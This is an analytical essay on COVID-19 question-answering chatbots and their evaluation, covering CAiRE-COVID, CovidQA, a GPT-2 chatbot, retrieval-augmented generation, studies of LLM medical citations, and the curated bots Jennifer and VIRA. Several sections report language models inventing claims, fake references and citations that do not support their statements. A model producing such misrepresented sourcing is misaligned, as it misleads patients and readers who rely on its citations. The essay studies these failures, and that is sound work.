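Suppose the keywords are "incubation", "period" and "COVID-19", and the search returns two paragraphs of about 100 words. The sentences and counts below are invented.

| | Paragraph A | Paragraph B |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted sentence | The mean incubation time of COVID-19 was 5 days. | The long incubation period of COVID-19 complicates contact tracing. |
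| Different keywords | 2 | 3 |
| Keyword occurrences | 4 | 6 |
| Keyword score | 0.2 × 4 + 10 × 2 = 20.8 | 0.2 × 6 + 10 × 3 = 31.2 |
| Reader scores | 8 and 7 | −1 and −3 |
| Combined confidence | 15 | 0.5 × 1 − 3 = −2.5 |
| Ranking score | 20.8 + 7.5 = 28.3 | 31.2 − 1.25 = 29.95 |

Paragraph B ranks first, although it doesn't answer the question and both readers gave it a negative score. Paragraph A matches one fewer keyword because it has "time" where the visitor typed "period". One more matched keyword adds 10 points, and the readers' confidence counts at half its value, so a paragraph without that keyword needs 20 more points of confidence to get the same score.

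That is probably close to the whole range of the readers' scores. If both of CAiRE-COVID's readers used a scale like that of the COVID-QA reader, which ran from about 1 to 12, the combined scores of their best and worst answers would differ by about 22 points. The formula also counts every keyword equally, so it loses BM25's useful distinction between rare words like "incubation" and words that occur nearly everywhere.

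### The CovidQA test

Su and colleagues tested their readers on CovidQA, which is a different dataset from COVID-QA. Tang, Nogueira and colleagues (2020), in *Rapidly Bootstrapping a Question Answering Dataset for COVID-19*, built it in about 23 hours in April 2020 as a stopgap until someone built a better test. They started from the Kaggle contest, where volunteers, including epidemiologists, doctors and medical students, had checked the most promising entries and arranged the findings in tables. Five of the paper's authors then located each article in CORD-19 and marked the words that gave the answer. CovidQA has 124 question-article pairs, drawn from 27 different questions and 85 articles.

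Four of the five annotators came from computer science, and none had medical expertise. Tang and colleagues argue that this matters little because people with medical training had already vetted the answers. Their argument is mostly fair, but the annotators sometimes had to use their own judgement. For the question "What proportion of patients are asymptomatic?", they marked "54 asymptomatic infected cases" as one answer. The total number of patients is elsewhere in the article, so a program could earn full marks for returning a sentence that doesn't give the proportion.

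The program receives a question and an article, and ranks the article's sentences. A sentence is correct if it contains a marked answer. Precision at one is the share of questions for which the top sentence is correct. Recall at three is the share of the correct sentences that appear among the top three, averaged over the questions. Mean reciprocal rank also gives some credit for correct sentences further down:

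$$\text{MRR} = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{i=1}^{|Q|} \frac{1}{\text{rank}_i}$$

where $\text{rank}_i$ is the position of the first correct sentence for question $i$, and a question with no correct sentence in the list adds zero. Take four questions with one correct sentence each, ranked first, second and fourth, with the last one missing from the list. Precision at one is 1/4, recall at three is 2/4, and mean reciprocal rank is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0)/4 = 0.44.

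Tang and colleagues wrote each question both as a full sentence and as search-engine keywords. The top three rows of the table are their results, and the rest come from Su and colleagues. T5 is a language model from Google, fine-tuned here on MS MARCO, a large collection of search-engine queries.

| System | Precision at one, questions | Recall at three, questions | Precision at one, keywords | Recall at three, keywords |
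|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.150 | 0.216 | 0.150 | 0.216 |
| BioBERT trained on SQuAD | 0.161 | 0.403 | 0.056 | 0.093 |
| T5 | 0.282 | 0.404 | 0.210 | 0.376 |
| CAiRE-COVID, BioBERT alone | 0.177 | 0.423 | 0.162 | 0.354 |
| CAiRE-COVID, XLNet reader alone | 0.169 | 0.415 | 0.185 | 0.431 |
| CAiRE-COVID, both readers | 0.192 | 0.477 | 0.215 | 0.446 |

For full questions, CAiRE-COVID's top sentence was right less than one time in five, even though the program was given an article containing the answer. The XLNet reader's F1 of 74.0 on BioASQ was a poor predictor of this result. A BioASQ reader works on a short passage, while CovidQA requires searching a whole article. Every CovidQA article also contains an answer, which Tang and colleagues themselves call unrealistic.

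Su and colleagues point out that their system had better recall at three than T5, but the comparison is shaky. All twelve precision and recall figures for their own readers are whole numbers divided by 130, although the published test set had 124 pairs, so they probably used a different version of the data. They also seem to have counted recall as a simple hit or miss, which is more generous than Tang and colleagues' method when an answer occurs in several sentences. The seven-point difference is only about nine questions, so it could easily be chance. Su and colleagues do warn that their mean reciprocal rank of 0.318 is not comparable with T5's 0.415, because their program considers only one sentence per paragraph.

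On its own, BioBERT's precision at one fell from 0.161 to 0.056 when it received keywords instead of a question, probably because SQuAD contains only well-formed questions. Inside CAiRE-COVID, it fell only from 0.177 to 0.162. The smaller drop may well be due to the keyword score, which doesn't depend on grammar. If so, weighting matched words heavily helped. Many people type phrases like "covid incubation period" into a search box, and a test made up only of full questions would have missed how poorly BioBERT alone handles them.

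None of these results include the search step. *AWS CORD-19 Search* (Bhatia, Liu and colleagues, 2020) came closer to testing a complete system. It used CovidQA's 27 questions to compare Amazon's search engine for CORD-19 with Google's COVID-19 Research Explorer and Covidex, an academic search engine. Amazon's annotators judged the results without knowing which engine had produced them. The text highlighted in the top result answered 9 of the 27 questions for Amazon, 8 for Google and 4 for Covidex. For the question "What is the incubation period of the virus?", Covidex's top result was a 2004 article about other deadly viruses, with plausible-looking figures highlighted.

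### A qualifier lost in the summary

CAiRE-COVID displays two kinds of summary below the highlighted sentences. The extractive summary copies three sentences from the papers. The abstractive summary is new text written by BART, a language model trained to summarize news stories from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. The program gives BART each top paragraph along with the answer spans and the question, then joins the resulting summaries.

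Su and colleagues show the system's output for the question "What are the risk factors for COVID-19?" One highlighted sentence, from a journal article on epilepsy, reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) suggested epilepsy may be a risk factor, "despite the lack of evidence". The abstractive summary repeats the sentence almost word for word but omits that phrase. A person with epilepsy who read only the summary would see the CDC's warning without learning that the article's author doubted it.

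The CDC later removed its statement about epilepsy from its website because evidence was lacking, according to *Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Seizure Control in Pediatric Epilepsy* (2025). Early reports linked epilepsy with more hospital admissions and deaths, but *COVID‐19 response in a long‐term care facility for people with epilepsy* (2024) describes little evidence that people with epilepsy are more likely to catch COVID-19, have worse symptoms or die of it. A bot that searches old papers can still quote the CDC's suggestion long after the CDC has withdrawn it.

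Su and colleagues had no COVID-19 summaries to test against, so they used summaries of debates and news. They scored the system's output with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one written by a person. Like F1, this kind of score barely drops when a summary loses a qualifier. If the original sentence were the reference, the shortened one would contain 21 of its 26 words and no others, for a word-overlap F1 of 0.89. The paper also reports that adding the answer spans improved ROUGE consistently, but on DUC 2007, one of the news datasets, summaries made with the spans and the question scored slightly lower than those made from the paragraphs alone.

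The extractive summary kept "despite the lack of evidence" because it copied the whole sentence. But one of its three sentences was itself a question, about which factors influence how severe the disease is. The program chooses the sentences whose vectors are most similar to that of the user's question.

Much larger language models have also broadened scientific claims when summarizing them. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten LLMs with the original texts. The researchers looked for changes such as turning a result about the patients in a study into a general statement or a recommendation. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind. The number rose to 65 in ChatGPT-4o's summaries, and to 80 when the researchers told it to avoid inaccuracies. Summaries by Anthropic's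 Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, and later ones may behave differently.

### Other ways to answer from the same papers

COVIDASK, from Korea University, avoids the search step that CAiRE-COVID depends on. In *Answering Questions on COVID-19 in Real-Time*, Lee, Yi and colleagues (2020) converted the possible answer phrases in about 37,000 abstracts into vectors in advance. When a question arrives, the program converts it too and looks up the closest phrases, which takes about a second. On the team's own test, the top sentence contained a correct answer for 36% of full questions but only 9% of keyword queries. Tang and colleagues found the same weakness in BioBERT, so it is not limited to one model. Training on real Google queries raised the keyword score but lowered the full-question score.

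Lee and colleagues also tried to make the program decline to answer when its score was too low, but they found no threshold that worked because correct answers often had low scores. Ranking recent papers or prestigious journals higher made the results worse on their test. The program leaves users to weigh answers that seem to conflict. In the sample output for "COVID-19 risk factors", the top answer is that the evidence is not sufficient to conclude that cancer patients have a higher risk of COVID-19, while the third is that patients with gynaecological cancers are prone to infection.

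CO-Search, from the software company Salesforce, uses a reader mainly to rank documents. It combines BM25 with a neural search, then multiplies a document's score by 1.1 for every candidate answer the reader finds in it (Esteva, Kale and colleagues, *CO-Search*, 2020). Other things being equal, two candidate answers are enough to lift a document that both searches rank tenth above one that both rank first but that contains none. The reader therefore has far more influence than in CAiRE-COVID, where a single keyword can outweigh it.

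CO-Search did well in TREC-COVID, a competition in which people with biomedical training judged whether the documents that search engines returned were relevant. In the first round's data, it ranked first of 102 automated systems for precision in the top ten, with a score of 0.79, when Esteva and colleagues counted only documents that someone had judged. But nobody had judged about a third of its top-ten results. When unjudged documents counted as irrelevant, its precision was 0.56, and it ranked 21st of 144 in a comparison that included systems with human help.

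Soni and Roberts (2020) independently tested Amazon's and Google's search engines on the same competition's questions in *An Evaluation of Two Commercial Deep Learning-Based Information Retrieval Systems for COVID-19*. They had 141 additional documents judged to make the comparison fair. On average, 72% of Amazon's top five documents were at least partly relevant, compared with 61% of Google's. A system called sabir, which used no machine learning and was based on software from the 1980s, reached 78%. Amazon's own evaluation had ranked its engine above Google's and Covidex, but it did not include sabir. Machine-learning systems overtook sabir in later rounds, once they could train on the competition's relevance judgements.

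Lu and colleagues took the most direct approach to conflicting papers. Their program uses BERT to extract an answer from each of the 100 abstracts that BM25 ranks highest, then sorts the answers into two to five groups by the words that tend to occur together in them. It presents each group as an "opinion" and shows how many answers support it. A reader can see that, of the answers about limiting transmission, 72 concern quarantine and distancing and 8 concern masks and hand-washing.

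However, the groups are often hard to interpret. One "opinion" on how hospitals use artificial intelligence is "Cesarean section", with five supporters. On risk factors for severe COVID-19, the largest group in papers from 2020 is labeled "Nosocomial infection" (infection caught in hospital), but its most common words include age, diabetes and hypertension. The program names each group after its most central answer, even if that answer doesn't describe the rest. The number of supporters is also a poor measure of evidence, because a large clinical trial and a brief comment that repeats someone else's estimate each count as one.

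## A GPT-2 chatbot that wrote its own answers about COVID-19

*A Qualitative Evaluation of Language Models on Automatic Question-Answering for COVID-19* (Oniani and Wang, 2020) describes a chatbot that learned from scientific papers but wrote its own sentences instead of quoting them. Oniani and Wang, both at the US hospital group Mayo Clinic, started from GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and trained it on about 9,000 CORD-19 articles.

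GPT-2 writes one token at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability based on the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of an answer with tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$ to a question $q$ is therefore

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n \mid q) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(w_t \mid q, w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Training GPT-2 on CORD-19 makes it more likely to produce word sequences typical of coronavirus papers. But the model doesn't search the papers when it answers, and it has no record of which paper a phrase came from.

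### Filtering and rating the answers

The raw answers were long and mostly irrelevant. Oniani and Wang therefore had a program split each one into sentences and keep the five most similar to the question. The program turned each sentence and the question into vectors, $e_s$ and $e_q$, and in most versions compared them by cosine similarity:

$$\text{sim}(e_s, e_q) = \frac{e_s \cdot e_q}{\|e_s\|\,\|e_q\|}$$

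They tried four ways of making the vectors: BERT, BioBERT, Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, and tf-idf, which counts words and gives rarer ones more weight. Like an extractive reader's span scores, all four filters measure how well a sentence fits the question, not whether it is true. No step removed duplicates, and some answers contained the same sentence twice.

Oniani and Wang tested the chatbot on 12 broad questions from the Kaggle contest, such as "What do we know about COVID-19 risk factors?" It answered each question five times with each filter, which made 240 answers. Two medical experts rated every answer out of 5, using categories that didn't require an answer to be true. An answer earned 5 if it at least partly answered the question or clearly attempted to. It earned 4 if it made sense and was somewhat related to the question but didn't answer it, and 3 if it only gave some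 other information about COVID-19. Answers that were hard to understand or entirely unrelated scored lower.

| Filter | First expert | Second expert | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 4.17 | 4.28 | 4.23 |
| BioBERT | 4.13 | 4.07 | 4.10 |
| tf-idf | 3.97 | 3.80 | 3.88 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder | 3.68 | 4.08 | 3.88 |

Oniani and Wang concluded that BERT was the best filter, but the evidence is weak. One expert ranked the Universal Sentence Encoder last, and the other ranked it second. In a trial with 20 answers, the correlation between their scores was only 0.39, so they met and agreed on identical scores for those 20. Across all 240 answers, including those 20, the correlation was still only 0.52. With 12 questions and raters who disagreed this much, a gap of a third of a point between filters could easily be due to chance.

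Scores varied much more between questions. Answers about vaccines and treatments averaged 4.70, while those about medical care averaged 2.65. To explain the low score, Oniani and Wang checked whether the question's terms occurred in CORD-19, but they listed terms from a different question, about information sharing.

The published samples contain false and unsupported claims that a high rating could hide. The answer about vaccines and treatments was readable and on topic, but it included the phrase "we present evidence", as a research paper would, in claiming that certain anti-inflammatory drugs could stop the infection in nonhuman primates. The chatbot had done no experiment. The answer about risk factors cited "the latest World Health Organization report" for a statement about travel, although the program could not look up reports. Asked about transmission, the chatbot wrote that all known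 animal hosts that had passed COVID-19 to people were "wild birds, including chickens, geese, mule deer, herons, and turkey". Mule deer are mammals, and birds are not a known source of COVID-19 in people. Oniani and Wang don't give this answer's score, but answers to the same question averaged 4.2.

### Extracted and generated answers

An extractive bot could have given the answer about mule deer only if a paper in its collection contained that sentence. Its quotations can still mislead, but a user who doubts one can open the paper and read the surrounding text. A generated sentence may not come from any paper, in which case the user has no source to check and can't tell this from the fluent scientific style.

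A model that writes its own answers can also help the public by combining several papers, leaving out jargon and answering the question as the person asked it, which a sentence copied from a virology paper rarely does. But any rewording can change the meaning, as when CAiRE-COVID's summary dropped the words "despite the lack of evidence".

### Retrieval-augmented generation

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) combined the two approaches in the same year. Its system first searches for passages, as an extractive bot does, and then a language model takes those passages as input and writes an answer.

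They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and searched them with a neural retriever, which compares the vector $q(x)$ of a question $x$ with the vector $d(z)$ of each passage $z$. The retriever picks the few passages with the highest product $d(z) \cdot q(x)$ and converts these products into weights $p(z \mid x)$ that add up to one. BART, the model that wrote CAiRE-COVID's summaries, then receives the question together with each passage and gives a probability to each possible answer $y$. In one version of the system, the overall probability of an answer is the weighted sum

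$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, z)$$

Suppose the retriever finds two passages about incubation periods, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 (all numbers are invented). BART gives "5 days" a probability of 0.6 with the first passage and 0.2 with the second, for a total of 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48. It gives "14 days" probabilities of 0.1 and 0.7, for a total of 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.28. The system answers "5 days", mainly because the passage that favours it fits the question better.

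On a set of real Google queries, this system gave exactly the right answer 44.5% of the time. The figure was 41.5% for a comparable system with an extractive reader and 36.6% for a much larger language model that answered without retrieving any passages. Developers can update the system by replacing its passages, without retraining it. That would have been useful in the pandemic, because Oniani and Wang's chatbot had to be retrained to take in new papers.

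However, the passages only influence what the model writes. When none of the retrieved passages contained the correct answer, the system still gave it 11.8% of the time, whereas an extractive reader would have scored zero. Lewis and colleagues count this as an advantage, and it is for trivia, but it also means that the model sometimes answers from memory and users can't tell when it is doing so.

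Current systems usually keep the search step and pass the results to a general-purpose LLM. Their answers can still contain false statements, according to *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*. Adding retrieved text can even turn a correct answer into a wrong one, as happened in earlier work cited by Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026) in *MedRAGChecker*.

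### SourceCheckup: matching statements to sources

A chatbot that searches can list its sources, which can make its answers seem almost as safe as quotations. But a working link shows only that a source exists. *When fluency outpaces provenance* treats whether the source supports the specific claim and whether it is adequate for the user's purpose as two separate questions.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, built a program called SourceCheckup to test whether the sources LLMs cite support their claims. Members of the team explain the procedure for an earlier version in Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024). The program generates medical questions from Mayo Clinic pages for patients, articles for doctors from the reference service UpToDate, and posts on a Reddit forum where people ask doctors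 for advice. Each LLM answers the questions and cites sources. SourceCheckup splits each answer into single statements, and GPT-4 judges whether each source supports each statement. A statement passes if at least one source in the same answer supports it, and an answer is fully supported only if every statement passes.

Doctors reviewed hundreds of statements and sources to test GPT-4 as an automatic judge. GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with one another. This is encouraging, but the comparison slightly favors GPT-4, because a consensus evens out individual quirks and is easier to match than one doctor's opinion.

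The 2025 study covered seven LLMs, 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. These figures suggest that the unsupported statements were concentrated in some of the answers. If each statement independently had a 70% chance of being supported, only 17% of answers with five statements would be fully supported, but just over half of GPT-4o's answers were.

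An unsupported statement may still be true, but some of the failures were serious. In the 2024 version of the study, GPT-4 with web search recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for an older type of defibrillator and cited a source that discussed only the newer type. It also wrote that the diagnostic criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to everyone, although its source concluded the opposite. Sources fully supported only 30% of its answers to questions based on the Reddit posts, which came from the public. Stanford HAI reports better results on questions from the Mayo Clinic and UpToDate.

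### Newer models and invented references

Newer models still don't reliably avoid this problem, especially when they cite from memory. In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-5 answer 40 medical questions with references in seven formats. In the common medical formats, 17% to 39% of the references matched no article in PubMed. When a reference did match, the article failed to support the claim about half the time for both models. The main difference was that GPT-5 made more claims, with 19 to 36 per answer, compared with 5 to 7 for GPT-4o and 10 for human experts.

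When Jin and colleagues asked GPT-4o and GPT-5 for PubMed ID numbers alone, every number led to a real article. But 96% of GPT-4o's claims and 86% of GPT-5's had no support in the article cited. GPT-5 cited a paper on imaging in keyhole surgery to support a claim about skin moisturisers. A program that checked only whether references exist would have passed every citation from both models.

The true rates of unsupported claims may be lower, because the judge was a small model that read only titles and abstracts and was right about 75% of the time on a similar test. People also sometimes cite articles that contradict their claims. Jin and colleagues ran the same judge on 57,000 citations in clinical guidelines, and it flagged about 5% as contradicting the guideline's statement. Reviewers confirmed 32 of the 100 flagged cases they examined, which suggests that cited articles contradict roughly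 1.5% of such statements.

A correct answer doesn't guarantee good references. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* reports that GPT-5 did at least as well as senior trainees on a 2024 orthopaedics exam but invented or misrepresented a third of its references, including some for correct answers.

Models that are given documents mostly don't need to invent references, but they can still cite sources that don't support their claims. In *VERICITE*, Ma, Chu and Fuhr (2026) tested four LLMs on 500 biomedical questions with retrieved PubMed abstracts, and only 27% to 41% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Giving the models the correct documents improved the answers but barely improved the citations.

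Good system design can do much better. In a 2025 competition from the same series as TREC-COVID, experts judged answers to 30 questions asked by people who were not clinicians. *Overview of TREC 2025 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track*, by Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues, gives full results for 17 systems. Experts found 80% to 100% of each system's answers acceptable, but the share of citations that supported their sentence ranged from 23% to 92%. The systems with the lowest and highest shares both used Llama models with eight billion parameters, so model size can't explain the gap. The search probably explains much of it, since 97% of the documents cited by the best system were relevant to the question, compared with 50% for the worst.

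A system built on GPT-5 answered all 30 questions acceptably, and 70% of its citations supported its answers. Llama 3.3, used as an automatic judge, put the citation figure at 94%. It gave all 17 systems higher scores than the experts did, so GPT-4's good agreement with doctors in SourceCheckup doesn't show that other automatic judges are reliable.

### Generated answers with exact quotations

In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined generation with extraction by asking LLMs to write an answer and attach an exact quotation to every claim. Fourteen models answered 222 machine-written questions from the same retrieved sections of four guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. A program checked whether each quotation occurred in the cited section. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an LLM, then judged whether the quotations alone supported the whole claim. If they supported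 only part of it, DeepSeek searched the sections for the missing evidence. The table gives results for eight of the models, as percentages of each model's claims.

| Model | With an exact quotation | Fully supported by quotations | Fully supported after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 97.6 | 72.0 | 92.3 |
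| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3 | 13.2 | 29.3 |

The other six were GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash, GLM-4.7 Flash and GLM-5.2. Most of the models could quote accurately, but many quoted too little. Claude Opus 5, for instance, wrote that a pregnant patient should hear about taking low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks' gestation. Its quotation supported the aspirin and the dose but not the timing.

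The search found the missing evidence for most such claims, so Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 scored low mostly because their quotations were incomplete, not because they invented claims. The judge found that quotations contradicted only 2 of about 7,000 claims. Telling the models explicitly that quotations must cover every point of a claim also improved most of their scores.

The judge's verdicts on support seem fairly reliable here. On 70 cases, its agreement with two human annotators, both authors of the paper, was 0.86 and 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators agreed with each other at 0.85. But Zhang and colleagues chose questions that the guidelines could answer, and expect lower scores where the evidence is missing.

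An accurately quoted guideline can still be out of date, and checking a claim against its own source won't reveal that. Ji and colleagues therefore also use a database of known medical relations. Their program splits an answer into single claims and labels each as supported, contradicted or neither. It also looks up the drugs and diseases in the database and adjusts its confidence in the claim. This could help if, for example, a retrieved passage seems to support a dangerous answer about whether people with asthma can safely take propranolol, a heart drug. When the database has no matching entry, the program relies on the retrieved text alone.

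## Jennifer and VIRA: chatbots with answers approved by people

In a curated bot, people write or approve each answer in advance and attach it to a question they expect. The program only matches what the user types to the closest of those questions. It can't cut a quotation short or invent a reference, because it prints only approved text. When a program writes its own answers, any check usually comes after someone has read them.

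This design was common among early vaccine chatbots. *Conversational AI and Vaccine Communication*, a 2023 review, found six, and only one could write its own replies.

### Jennifer's volunteers

Jennifer, a chatbot for general questions about COVID-19, went online on 8 March 2020, eight days before the release of CORD-19. *Jennifer for COVID-19* (Li, Grandison and colleagues, 2020) reports that the team designed and released the first version within 24 hours. They could work this fast because the company Juji already had software for running chatbots, so Jennifer mainly needed questions and answers.

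By June, more than 160 volunteers from 141 institutions had helped supply the answers. They collected questions, prepared answers from sources they considered reputable, and revised them as information changed. The answers also went through a two-stage check. The team published a bank of 3,924 questions sorted into 944 groups, or about four per group. Grouping saves work because one approved answer can serve every wording of a question.

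Case numbers changed too often for anyone to write answers about them by hand, so volunteers wrote sentence templates and a program filled in new figures every day. People approved the templates but not the figures, so an error in the data could reach users without anyone having read it.

Jennifer's response depends on how closely a question matches a stored one. If the match is close, the user gets the stored answer. At medium confidence, the software lists similar questions and lets the user choose. Juji's *Customer Service Chatbots* gives the example of a website visitor who asks "where do I sign up" when the nearest stored question is "Where do I log in?" The bot suggests the stored question instead of assuming that the two mean the same. At low confidence, it gives no answer. According to Juji's *Customize Q&A and Fallback*, unanswered questions appear on a dashboard, where the people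 running a bot can deal with them.

### What an answer rate measures

By 18 June 2020, Jennifer had answered 1,059 of the 1,480 questions people had typed, or just under 72%. After six months of use, it had answered 76% of the 2,982 questions it had received over 1,252 sessions. If both counts began at the launch and followed the same rules, Jennifer answered about 80% of the questions that arrived after mid-June. The volunteers' additions probably helped raise the rate.

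Li and colleagues sensibly left out questions that users picked from menus, since those always have an answer. But the answer rate still measures only how often the bot answered, not whether its answers fitted the questions. Suppose a bot answers 76 of 100 questions and 70 of the answers fit. If its developer lowers the confidence threshold, it might answer 90, of which 73 fit. The answer rate rises by 14 points, but wrong answers nearly triple, from 6 to 17. A low rate isn't always bad either, since the bot should decline questions outside its subject.

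Watching people look for information is a better test, and an online experiment with 77 people compared Jennifer with a search engine. The experiment was too small to show whether Jennifer was slightly better or worse. If the two groups were equal in size and half of the search-engine users succeeded at a task, a study of this size would probably miss any difference smaller than about 30 percentage points.

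### VIRA's list of vaccine concerns

VIRA, the Vaccine Information Resource Assistant, covered a narrower subject than Jennifer and is much more fully documented. IBM Research and Johns Hopkins University's International Vaccine Access Center launched it in July 2021, on a website and on WhatsApp, to answer questions about COVID-19 vaccines. *Benchmark Data and Evaluation Framework for Intent Discovery Around COVID-19 Vaccine Hesitancy* (Gretz, Toledo and colleagues, 2022) describes the system and its conversations with users.

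VIRA is built around a list of concerns, which grew from 100 to 181. The team took the first ones from Twitter posts, questions at public Zoom forums and existing pages of frequently asked questions, and added others after reading what users typed. Some are questions, such as "Is the vaccine halal?", but others are statements, such as "I am concerned I will be a guinea pig", because people who distrust a vaccine often don't phrase their doubts as questions.

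Medical and public health experts wrote and vetted several replies to each concern, none longer than 280 characters. The bot picks one at random, which makes it sound less repetitive. But the replies differ in content as well as tone, so one person may get a detail or caveat that another doesn't.

The experts also chose the wording to persuade. According to *Chatbot-Delivered COVID-19 Vaccine Communication Message Preferences of Young Adults*, they considered evidence that emotional messages about social and physical consequences have broad influence. Johns Hopkins, which runs the public website, tells users there that "VIRA cannot write a new response".

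### Matching a message to a concern

A word list first screens each typed message for abusive language, which gets a stock reply. A small classifier then separates greetings, goodbyes and simple reactions from questions and concerns. Only the questions and concerns go on to the main classifier, a large RoBERTa model.

Here RoBERTa scores the 181 concerns on the list instead of spans in a passage. Such a classifier usually converts its scores to probabilities in the same way as an extractive reader converts its start scores. VIRA replies to the concern with the highest probability if that probability is at least 0.296. For comparison, an even spread over 181 concerns would give each one less than 0.006. If no concern reaches the threshold, or if the user gives a reply a thumbs-down, VIRA shows a menu of the three most likely concerns. The menu also has options for "none of these" and for not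 having raised a concern, and the team uses these choices to improve the system.

To train the classifier, Gretz and colleagues showed crowdworkers each concern and asked them to express it three ways, as if chatting with a knowledgeable friend. They used only workers whose phrasings shared few words with the original, so that the classifier had to learn more than word matching. After cleaning, they had 7,990 phrasings, including 324 from real chats.

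### How often the match is right

On phrasings held back for testing, the classifier had a precision of 0.88, a recall of 0.77 and an F1 of 0.82. These scores count whole messages here, not shared words. Precision is the share of matched messages that were matched to the right concern, and recall is the share of all messages that were. Dividing recall by precision (0.77/0.88) shows that the classifier matched 87.5% of messages to some concern. Of every 100 test messages, it therefore matched 77 correctly and 10 or 11 wrongly, and declined to match the other 12 or 13. An answer rate like Jennifer's would be about 88%, including all the wrong matches.

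The team set the threshold at the lowest value that kept precision above 0.85 on a separate sample, accepting that up to 15% of replies in that sample would address the wrong concern. A higher threshold would have produced fewer wrong replies but more menus. An error rate of 15% may be tolerable for a question about whether a vaccine is kosher, but it seems high for one about a previous allergic reaction, and the published design doesn't set a stricter threshold for such concerns.

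The test was also easier than real use, because every phrasing belonged to one of the 181 concerns, while real users can ask about things that aren't on the list. Gretz and colleagues therefore also tried the classifier on real chats. They took 200 messages that it had matched to a common concern and, for half of them, replaced the concern with a randomly chosen one. Three annotators then judged whether each message and concern had a similar meaning. The classifier's accuracy was 0.85.

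The 85% figure probably overstates how reliable the classifier was with real users, because it includes the swapped pairs. A concern drawn at random from the list will rarely fit the message, so nearly all of those 100 pairs should count as correct. If all of them did, the remaining 70 correct judgements (0.85 × 200 − 100) came from the 100 real matches, and only about 70% of those were right. The true share is somewhat higher if a few swapped concerns happened to fit. The annotators may also have rejected some matches whose replies would still have been useful.

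The researchers ran the finished classifier, with its full list, over ten months of past conversations, so the result also does not show what answers people received at the time. Someone who asked about Omicron when the variant first appeared was using a version with a shorter list.

### What users did with VIRA

The record covers 8,088 conversations between July 2021 and May 2022, averaging about 3.5 user messages each. About 28% of the 28,202 messages involved a choice in the feedback menu. That menu appears only after a low-confidence match or a thumbs-down, so the bot's first attempt must have failed fairly often.

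Some users tried to break the system. On 29 and 30 July 2021 it received so many toxic messages that the researchers left those days out of the data. Fixed replies help here because users can't provoke a curated bot into producing a sentence that its experts didn't approve.

*Usability and Credibility of a COVID-19 Vaccine Chatbot for Young Adults* (Weeks, Sangha and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which 58 people in US cities tried VIRA and filled in a questionnaire. The researchers also interviewed 11 people, six of whom had completed the questionnaire. Most found the bot easy to use, and 78% disagreed with the statement that its responses were irrelevant. But only 50% agreed that it "understood me well", and 49% thought it handled errors well. These last two figures may be lower because a reply can be on the right subject without addressing what the person asked.

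Health workers in the interviews wanted more detailed replies that took account of what a person already knew. One questionnaire respondent wanted to ask about her own health. VIRA can do little of this because it matches each message to at most one concern and replies with text written for everyone who has that concern. Some participants valued being able to ask in private. One health worker gave people the web address so they could ask at home what they had been too embarrassed to ask her.

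The participants were a friendly audience. 55 of the 58 had been vaccinated, the recruiters excluded anyone who would definitely refuse a vaccine, and the advertisements carried the Johns Hopkins name. Weeks and colleagues didn't measure whether VIRA changed anyone's mind. Gretz and colleagues mention an experiment with a different vaccine chatbot in which 20% of participants moved in favour of vaccination, but they were crowdworkers, not people who had come with their own worries.

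For *VIRATrustData* (Friedman, Sedoc and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers labelled 3,025 messages from real users of VIRA according to how much trust they expressed. A quarter showed low trust in the vaccine or the institutions behind it, for example "the vaccine is a tool for government control". Only 1% showed distrust of the chatbot itself, for example "You are not answering my question".

This doesn't mean that 99% of users trusted VIRA. The crowdworkers labelled 62% of the messages neutral, and the researchers left out every conversation with a message flagged as profane, which presumably excluded some of the angriest users. Users who closed the page after a useless reply left no message to label.

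### The work of keeping answers current

An answer stays approved even after the facts behind it change, which may happen within days. Outdated answers were one of the problems raised in nine interviews about Jennifer. VIRA's list includes "Where are we required to wear masks now?" and "Who is required to get vaccinated under the federal vaccine mandate?" An expert's reply to either becomes false when the rule changes. The classifier will still match the question correctly, so neither its accuracy nor the answer rate will reveal the problem.

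New concerns also create work. Questions about Omicron rose in December 2021 and January 2022, and interest in boosters peaked in December and April. Gretz and colleagues tested whether software could find such concerns without help. Four programs grouped similar messages from each month and proposed a concern for each group. The best program found 45% of the concerns that were common in a month, and about 60% of its proposals corresponded to one of them. That is useful to someone reading the logs, but far from good enough to replace them.

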